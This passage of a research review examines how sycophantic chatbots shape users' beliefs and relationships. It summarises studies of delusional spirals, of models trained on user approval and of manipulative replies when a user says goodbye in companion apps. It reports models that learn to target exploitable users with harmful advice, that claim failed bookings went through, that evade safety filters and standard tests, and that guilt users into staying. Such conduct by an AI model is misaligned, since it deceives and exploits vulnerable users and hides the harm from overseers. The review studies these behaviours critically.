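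None of the experiments comes close to meeting all of these conditions. The false memories lasted a week, and the changes in moral judgement lasted up to two weeks, though the doubts about drift still apply. Li and colleagues measured self-image only once after the chat. They describe the shifts as "state-like", meaning temporary, but think they might accumulate over repeated conversations. Self-verification theory gives some reason to doubt that they would, since people tend to seek out others who see them as they see themselves. If Ruth and her sister were still talking, her sister would probably remind her that she used to audit companies for a living.

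The moral-judgement experiment offers a limited test of whether a change in one judgement spreads to others. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. If their values had become more lenient, they should have wanted milder punishments, but these ratings didn't reliably fall. In the smaller group that the chatbot pushed towards strictness, punishment ratings were reliably higher only after two weeks. Teng and colleagues suggest that punishment is a separate kind of judgement and point out that the prompt didn't target it. A better test would be whether people who had learned to excuse the manager also excused a professor who gave a friend's son a place at university.

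Most of the evidence on conduct concerns what people say they intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. People who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI began to approach their close relationships differently, possibly because friends and relatives seemed like hard work by comparison.

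Such a change could matter even if it never appeared in a questionnaire. A woman may still describe herself as a loyal friend long after she has stopped phoning anyone. Almost all the outcomes in these studies, including the randomised ones, are participants' own ratings. Random assignment can show that a chatbot changed a rating, but not how well that rating reflects the person's life. Descriptions from friends, or records of what people did over the following months, would be better evidence.

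### When people want to change

Some people want to change. Recovery from alcoholism often involves no longer thinking of oneself as a drinker, and treatment for depression may aim to change a patient's belief that she is worthless. The effects of successful treatment should last, spread to the rest of the patient's life and influence what she does. These criteria therefore measure how deep a change is, and other criteria are needed to tell good changes from harmful ones.

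An obvious difference is whether the person knows about the influence and chose its direction. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested mental-health chatbots that openly imitated the user. Many participants were more receptive to the advice because it resembled what they would have said themselves, and one remarked, "I do give the best advice after all!"

By contrast, the chatbot in the moral-judgement experiment concealed its aim. Many of its points were probably reasonable, and it was instructed to make people's ratings better justified. But it chose its side based on the participant's first rating, so it could defend the manager to one person and criticise him to another. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, because the chatbot chose its side without regard to which side had the better reasons.

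Consent is not enough, however. Patients usually ask for therapy to recover lost memories, yet *Remembering what did not happen*, a review of research on hypnosis and memory, warns that this therapy can create false ones, especially when it goes on for a long time. The MIT Media Lab mentions "therapeutic memory reframing" as a possible use of AI-altered images. Helping a patient see that a childhood accident wasn't her fault would change what a true memory means to her, but replacing that memory with a happier, false one would deceive her, even if she felt better for it.

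Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed doesn't settle the matter either, because a change in someone's values also changes the standard they use to judge it. Committed members of a high-pressure religious group, for example, may sincerely approve of what the group has done to them.

A better sign is whether the change leaves the person more able to manage without whoever caused it. Therapists generally hope their patients will eventually stop needing them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that praise from an AI can increase people's confidence at first, but that repeated and excessive praise can lead to overconfidence and emotional dependence. A depressed person may well deserve the first few compliments and benefit from them, but a sycophantic chatbot would pay the same compliments to someone in a manic episode.

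## How does constant agreement turn a suspicion into a conviction?

A chatbot can make a user certain of a falsehood without trying to persuade her, just by agreeing a little too often with what she writes. She takes the agreement as evidence, grows more confident, and states the belief more often, which draws more agreement. In a mathematical model of this process, even a user who reasons flawlessly can become 99% sure of something false. Experiments with people support parts of the model, but in a large test of everyday decisions, ordinary sycophantic advice moved people away from their first inclinations.

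In most of the experiments so far, the chatbot had a position to defend or a goal to pursue. A sycophantic chatbot needs neither. It will agree with Ruth on Monday that her sister is after Tom's insurance money, and on Tuesday that her sister has been a saint. Nobody chose the belief she ends up with. Training on human feedback encourages this behaviour even if developers don't ask for it.

### One round of conversation

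Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a single user talking to a single chatbot about a question with two possible answers. Their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
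2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. One might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other a report of a child's severe allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should shift a belief. The user multiplies the odds of the belief by how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how likely it would be if the belief were false. The evidence in the model is weak, since each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one. A report that points to danger therefore multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5, and a report that points to safety divides them by 1.5.

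The sycophancy rate is the probability that the chatbot chooses its report to please the user in any given round. In those rounds, it picks whichever report will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. In the other rounds it is impartial, picking one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reporting it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the rate was very roughly 50–70% for leading models. They simulated one sycophantic chatbot that could make up evidence and another that could report only true evidence.

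The researchers count a conversation as a "catastrophic" delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds.

### Twelve steps to certainty

Each report multiplies or divides the odds by the same amount, so the reports' combined effect depends only on the number for the falsehood minus the number against it.

| Lead of reports for the falsehood | User's confidence in it |
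|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 97.5% |
| 11 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Only 40% of an impartial chatbot's reports favour the falsehood, so the chance of the falsehood ever being ahead by 12 reports is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A truthful but sycophantic chatbot chooses which of two pieces of evidence to share with a user who has said that vaccines are dangerous. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety, so both do 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64% of rounds, at least one piece points to danger, and the chatbot truthfully reports it. If the chatbot chose at random, she would hear support for her fear only 40% of the time. The same selection would give a user who says that vaccines are safe truthful support 84% of the time.

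The early rounds therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the truthful chatbot is sycophantic in every round. While the user is undecided, its tendencies to support each view cancel out, and 40% of reports favour the falsehood, as with an impartial chatbot. But as she leans towards danger, she voices that opinion more often, and once she is more than about 71% sure, most of the reports she receives support it. She passes that point if, by chance, she receives three more reports for the falsehood than against it. With these settings, she would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in about 15% of conversations.

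### Unwarned and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each sycophancy rate, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. When the chatbot could make up evidence, even 10% sycophancy made spirals significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At 100%, half of the users spiralled. At that rate, the replies contained no information about vaccines, so users who had started out identical became convinced of opposite things, depending largely on what they happened to say early on.

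To check whether some of this harm could come from false information in general, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, because random errors don't build on what the user has just said. When they restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence, spirals became less common but still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was again significant at 10%.

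The users in those simulations assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Other simulations used forewarned users, who knew that it might be sycophantic and had to estimate how often from its replies. Spirals were much rarer among them. A forewarned user who notices that the chatbot always agrees with her stops treating its agreement as evidence. She stays roughly undecided, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth.

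Forewarning worked least well against moderate sycophancy and selective truth. When the chatbot could make up evidence, forewarned users were at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%, but the risk fell at higher rates as the flattery became obvious. When the chatbot was truthful, their risk was higher than with an impartial one at every rate from 20% upwards. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to forewarned users because it sometimes had no agreeable fact to report, which made its sycophancy harder to detect.

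Some risk remains because a chatbot that is impartial half the time still provides information, so a sensible user gives its reports some weight. Now and then she receives a long run of reports that agree with her and can't tell which ones the chatbot chose to please her. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

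The remaining risk is small, however. By Bayes' rule, a user who fully understands how the chatbot might behave will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The researchers argue that even a small risk matters when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." Real warnings also give people far less information than the simulated users had. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals the press reported widely, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on spiralling.

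### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That claim seems too strong for the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption and has no other source of information. A real person who paid less attention to the chatbot, or who talked to someone else, would be safer than this user.

The model's most important omission is other people. Suppose a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood also has an impartial friend, whose remarks favour it 40% of the time. In the model, it would take about seven of the friend's remarks to offset five from a truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic. A friend who visits weekly would struggle to offset a nightly chat, although a remark from someone who knows the family may deserve more weight than a chatbot's message.

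The model also leaves out emotion and mental illness. Its user doesn't care which answer is true, whereas Ruth might be frightened of losing her money, or too embarrassed to apologise to her sister after accusing her. Mental illness can lead people to draw firm conclusions from little evidence. If a user treated each report as doubling the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, a lead of 7 would take her past 99%. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a question with two answers and can't show how often spirals happen to real people.

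### A number game

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way and then tested it on people. In their analysis, the chatbot gives examples that fit the user's current guess, and she mistakes them for a fair sample. On average, users' beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes surer of the guess she started with.

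In the test, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with GPT-5.1 supplying further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all the numbers were even. For someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two", 8-10-12 would seem to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 would show that it was wrong. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the researchers didn't tell the chatbot how to choose examples, only 5.9% found it. Confidence in this group rose about as much as in the group whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses.

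The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident without making them more accurate. It is less clear that flattery caused this. Of the people whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. People given examples chosen to contradict their guesses didn't find the rule reliably more often than people given examples chosen to confirm them (14.1% against 8.4%). Most people also have less at stake in a number sequence than in a quarrel with a relative.

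### Quarrels and apologies

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents approved 39% of the time, and the models approved far more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Overall, the paper reports that AI approved 49% more often than humans, which appears to mean percentage points.

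Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user's conduct. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. Those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" than those who read the critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to make amends (about half a point). These differences were smaller, presumably because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

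Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, which is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

People rated the flattering version's answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much.

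Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral group, or one that had no conversation at all, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Each participant had only one conversation, so the results show that agreement can raise a person's confidence once, but not whether the effect grows from week to week.

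### When flattering advice moderates people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare talking to a chatbot with deciding alone. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, and how a stock price would change. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

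The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices were less close together, but still not detectably further apart than those of people who decided alone.

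The most likely explanation is that the advice contained useful information. People became more accurate on questions with a right answer, and their choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or raised more objections. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as the forewarned users in the simulations do, so only unusual amounts distort their choices. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly showed more moderation than less frequent users.

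The two teams also disagree about what users want. In this experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could be right if people prefer flattery to criticism but dislike more flattery than they are used to.

This is good evidence that ordinary sycophantic advice doesn't usually make people more extreme, and a reason not to treat the simulated spirals as a forecast for the average user. It is weaker evidence about someone like Ruth, because participants had only one short chat about each decision, and most of the decisions were impersonal. A chatbot can give a user new facts about investment, but almost all its information about Ruth's sister comes from Ruth, so it would mostly repeat her own suspicions back to her.

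### Loops that also change the chatbot

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, only the user changes, while the chatbot follows the same rule in every round. Real chatbots adapt because they receive the earlier conversation as input each time they write a reply, so a long chat full of suspicion makes a suspicious reply more likely. The original ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words at once, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), and later systems can take in far more.

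*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Mental Health in 2026) calls this process bidirectional belief amplification. In its account, the chatbot's replies strengthen the user's belief, and the user's more confident messages then push the replies further in the same direction. Meanwhile, the user grows attached to the chatbot and sees less of the people who might disagree.

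Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both a worried employee and a chatbot in 300 short conversations. Each began with the employee asking whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy of the model rated how paranoid each message was. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, with coefficients of 0.37 for the chatbot's influence on the employee and 0.45 for the reverse. This shows that the model's text can escalate in a loop. As the researchers acknowledge, it is weak evidence about people, because the same model wrote and rated both sides, and some of the simulated chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia.

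The paper's title refers to a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, usually because one passed it to the other. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot isn't psychotic and so has no delusion to pass on. That is a fair criticism of the name, but the proposed loop doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything.

In June 2026 another group of psychiatric researchers proposed a more detailed hypothesis, the "amplification spiral". Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, distinguish three chatbot behaviours that may combine to build a delusion. Suppose Ruth writes that her sister has been "circling" since the funeral:

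- **Linguistic alignment** is copying the user's wording and style. The reply also uses the word "circling".
- **Hyperpersonalised generation** is building new material out of the user's own ideas and history. The reply connects the sister's recent visit to a loan that Ruth mentioned in March.
- **Sycophancy** here means validating the belief without questioning it. The reply tells Ruth that her instincts are sound.

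There is separate evidence for each behaviour. For example, one analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o found that the chatbot adapted to the user's language mostly at the start, while users gradually adapted to the chatbot's. Nobody has shown that the three behaviours together cause delusions, and Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established a causal link. They also distinguish between people whose existing psychotic illness gets worse and previously healthy people who develop a new false belief. For the second group, they think cult recruitment and conspiracy theories may be better comparisons than schizophrenia.

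*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on how much weight a user gives to each reply. In the Bayesian model, that weight is the factor of 1.5, and it changes with trust. The paper suggests that memory, a consistent persona and a warm manner all make a chatbot seem more reliable, so the same statement changes the user's mind more. A user who multiplied the odds by only 1.2 each time would need a lead of 26, instead of 12, to pass 99%.

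### How to test these explanations

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different predictions. Some of those in the table follow from the accounts without appearing in the papers.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | A more sycophantic chatbot drives undecided, unwarned users to both extremes, even if it reports only true facts | After weeks of use, opinions are no more spread out than with an impartial chatbot |
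| Dohnány and colleagues | Suspicion grows on both sides of the chat, and clearing the chatbot's history slows it down | Users' suspicion grows just as fast when the chatbot starts afresh every day |
| Augustin and colleagues | Copying, personal elaboration and agreement together produce more conviction than agreement alone | Agreement alone produces the whole effect |
| Morrin and colleagues | The same statement changes beliefs more when the chatbot has a memory and a consistent persona | Neither feature makes a difference when the wording is the same |

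Researchers could test most of these predictions ethically by using harmless beliefs, or by making a chatbot less sycophantic than usual for some users. Existing experiments rarely separate the effect of agreement from the effects of a chatbot's other behaviors. For example, the police chatbot that increased false memories both agreed with witnesses and elaborated on what they said, so its effect could have come from either.

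Cause and effect will be harder to separate in people who become ill. Morrin and colleagues point out that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, because someone who has started to find the world frightening may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. In some reported cases the conviction weakened when the person stopped using the chatbot, which suggests that the chats helped sustain it. In others it persisted, which could happen if the chats had triggered an existing vulnerability to psychosis. Dated chat logs could show whether heavier use came before stronger conviction, but a person may be falling ill for weeks before her messages look strange.

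## Why would a chatbot come to exploit vulnerable users without being told to?

A chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to exploit some of them, even if nobody intends it, because exploiting those users earns approval. Researchers have produced the full effect only in simulations, where a model learned to give harmful advice to the few users who would reward it and behaved normally with everyone else. Evidence from real products supports parts of the explanation.

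### How the incentive arises

Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that people rate highly, whatever their reason for the rating. People may rate an answer highly because it was useful, but also because it changed what they believe, want or notice. If the investment firm trains its chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers like Ruth give a thumbs-up when it praises a risky loan to a nephew, later versions will praise such loans more often.

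Training on users' ratings can favour different answers for different people, because a user's thumbs-up is attached to a conversation that may reveal her age, grief and bank balance. Ratings from paid workers mostly avoid this risk. The model usually has no information about the worker who will rate its answer, so training can only favour answers that please such workers in general.

Training on customer approval can teach a chatbot to flatter users who prefer flattery, even if they are a small minority. Suppose, as an invented example, that 98% of customers approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of flattery 40% of the time, and that the reverse is true for the other 2%. Giving everyone honest advice then earns approval 79.2% of the time, and flattering everyone earns it 40.8% of the time. Giving the majority honest advice and flattering the 2% earns it 80% of the time. Training therefore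 favours the mixed policy, provided the model can tell the two groups apart. The firm would see only a slight rise in customer satisfaction.

### A simulated test

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, and repeated this with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

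| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Having tried something risky, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
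| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about selling the pharmacy's medicines to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

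Every user in these runs rewarded harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hearing a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Background notes described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful answers. Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

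A note saying that someone is gullible is a strong hint, so the researchers tried other cues, with exploitable users making up half the total. In one version, the exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users whose notes mentioned gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they wrote next. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

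The model therefore doesn't need a concept of weakness. It can use any detail that predicts a good rating, which among real users could be loneliness or a recent death. However, exploitable users in this experiment are not quite the same as vulnerable users. Training would reward the model for encouraging a cheerful gambler who enjoys it, but not for giving bad advice to a bereaved man who responds with a thumbs-down.

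### Why the safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from inventing successful bookings. But the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often let this through, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error messages. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but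 the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. One sycophancy test asks a quiz question and adds the user's own guess to see whether the model gives in. These questions don't resemble a gullible user asking for permission to gamble, so they give the model no cue to behave badly. When only 2% of users in training were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The developer could test the model on conversations like those used in training, but outside testers usually don't have them.

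The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, although it often also described manipulating the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent.

### From simulated users to real ones

In the four basic settings, the researchers rewarded harmful behaviour and got it, since the booking system always failed and risky choices tended to turn out pleasantly. But they didn't build in the findings about targeting, filters and safety tests, some of which surprised them. Harmful behaviour also increased when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the original model. However, they couldn't get training to work reliably on conversations of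 up to ten turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

Meta has since trained a larger model on the reactions of real people (Han, Chen et al., 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a message, and they do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained one model to predict these hearts, then trained Llama 3 70B to score well on those predictions as well as on helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

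That version was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model that predicted hearts also marked down some appropriate refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The chatbot began saying "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in every message. This was because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, which made "bye" an incidental predictor of approval, like a favourite colour.

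This confirms that training on approval changes how a chatbot treats real people, and that users reward the change most in emotional conversations. Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so their test can't show whether the model learned to treat some users differently from others.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

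OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

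Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the metrics look good.

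In this episode, as in the simulations, user approval was part of the training signal and the usual tests missed the result. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery was also obvious enough for the company to notice within days, whereas a model that flattered only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

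OpenAI said it would give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage answers that users soon regret trusting, such as a false report that a flight is booked. But it might not discourage a chatbot from making users dependent on it, because a dependent user may be satisfied for years.

### Warmth and accuracy

A chatbot can also fail sad users without being trained on user approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content the same as far as possible. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

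The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, but happiness and anger made no clear difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

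Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold style, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors. The warm models mostly did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm human writing often avoids contradicting people, so a model that learns the warmth also learns the avoidance.

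No people took part in these tests, and adding a sentence about sadness to a trivia question only crudely simulates grief. The result still matters for companion chatbots, because their developers deliberately make them warm and their users often write when they are unhappy.

### Saying goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they profit when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chats between people and chatbots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share could exceed half among the longest ones. A goodbye is a clear signal that the app is about to lose the user's attention.

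The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They judged the reply to the goodbye manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

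To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
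| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

(A few replies in the apps simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiment didn't test.)

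The often-quoted claim that these tactics increase engagement up to 14 times can only refer to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, which relies on the fear of missing out. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five tactics, and enjoyment explained none. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might with a person.

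Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but these volunteers had chatted with the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in it every night since her husband died might respond very differently to "I exist solely for you." Another experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, but the experiment didn't test guilt or longer relationships.

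Market pressure may not discourage the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message. When another 1,137 people read the same replies, those who saw the needy or controlling ones were much more inclined to give up the app, but those who saw the "one more thing" message were no more inclined to do so than those who saw a neutral farewell.

The study can't show where the manipulative replies came from. A company might have asked for them, training on engagement might have selected them, or the model might have copied possessive lovers from fiction. Users also create the characters on several of these apps, so some replies could reflect their designs. The effect of training depends on what is rewarded. Rewarding hearts taught Meta's chatbot to say "bye" too often and end conversations early, and rewarding time spent would presumably have the opposite effect.

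### Do companies optimise for time spent?

Some companies openly optimise for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Meta's main measures of success were how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did with them. In week-long trials, the best versions raised regularity of use by 8.8% and activity among active users by 19.4%. Meta chose training examples partly by whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. It also applied safety filters and tracked faults such as preachiness, but both main measures can rise either because users enjoy the characters or because they can't stop using them.

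OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It says the company also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, concluded instead that OpenAI had tuned the chatbot to increase interaction.

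Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can increase use of its chatbot without measuring how long people spend on it. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their training signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A user may return every day because the chatbot is useful, or because they are lonely and have stopped calling anyone else.

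Internal records could help settle the matter by showing which signals the company trains on, how much each one counts, and whether it has ever rejected a version that brought people back more often but served them worse. A randomised trial would be better evidence. The company could give some users a version that flatters less and lets them leave without protest, then compare their wellbeing and social contact with those of other users several months later. It would need to report results for the heaviest users separately, because an average could hide harm to a few.

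Outsiders can run a more limited test by sending the same question from accounts that differ only in signs of distress and comparing the answers, but it is hard to know which signs to vary. In the simulation, a tester who compared gullible users with independent ones would have found no difference if the model's answers had instead depended on users' favourite colour.

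## Who is more easily influenced, and when?

People differ considerably in how much a chatbot influences them, but there is little direct evidence that vulnerable people are influenced more than others. The clearest signs come from older adults with lower cognitive scores and adults with low self-esteem, each in one small experiment. The evidence on dependence is somewhat better, and suggests that dependence is most likely among the heaviest users and people who trust the chatbot most. The claim that the same change in belief harms vulnerable people more is inferred from their circumstances, because experiments don't measure it.

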